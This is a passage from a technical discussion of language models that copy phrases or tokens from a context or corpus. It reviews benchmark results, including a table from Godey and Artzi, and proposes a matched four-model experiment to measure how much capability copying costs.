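In CoG-2, copying more phrases than the best setting allowed made the same trained model write worse. kNN-LM's small losses on reasoning were also caused by retrieval, since only the datastore changed. No results exist for NPM, CoG, CoG-2 or FoSS on mathematics, programming or following instructions, because little has been invested in these models. The lack of results is therefore not evidence that copying would fail at those tasks.

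CoG-2 and FoSS scored near chance on several science and medical tests, but so did the ordinary GPT-2, which left hardly any ability for copying to reduce.

Godey and Artzi made a fairer comparison by training models with and without the copying output on the same text with the same settings, then fine-tuning both on the same instructions. These are the results for their 1.7-billion-parameter models with standard attention.

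| Test | Ordinary model | With copying from the context |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 13.9 | 17.5 |
| GSM8K | 28.9 | 33.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 20.4 | 21.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 41.2 | 43.0 |

Here a copying mechanism raised capability on every test, but these models can always generate a token from their fixed vocabulary instead of copying. That option seems to matter, since an earlier design that copies a token whenever the context contains it did worse in Godey and Artzi's comparisons. Removing the fixed vocabulary would be much more restrictive, because the model would then always have to copy.

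A matched test of copying from a corpus would need four models with encoders of the same size, the same training text and the same instruction data:

- an ordinary model with no corpus
- an ordinary model that reads retrieved passages in its prompt
- a model that chooses between phrases and fallback tokens
- a model that copies everything, including single tokens

The last three models would share one corpus. Comparing the second and third would show how much capability is lost by copying phrases instead of reading them, and comparing the third and fourth would show how much is lost by dropping the vocabulary. The tests should include two-fact questions, mathematics and invented languages, where copying helps least, as well as rare names, where it helps most.

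The comparison should also cover several model sizes, because a loss in capability that shrinks as models grow would suggest a lack of investment, while one that stays the same would suggest a problem with the method. Such a comparison is feasible at the scale of current copying models. Godey and Artzi's runs took about 50 hours each on one recent Nvidia chip for models with 135 million parameters, and about 900 hours on another for models with 1.7 billion. The phrase table would add to that time, and if it needed as much storage per token as NPM, the corpus would have to be much smaller than 200 billion tokens.

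The researchers would also have to record how long the copied pieces were, because the fourth model might match the others on every test by copying one token at a time. Every word would then have a source, but people could learn almost nothing from those sources.
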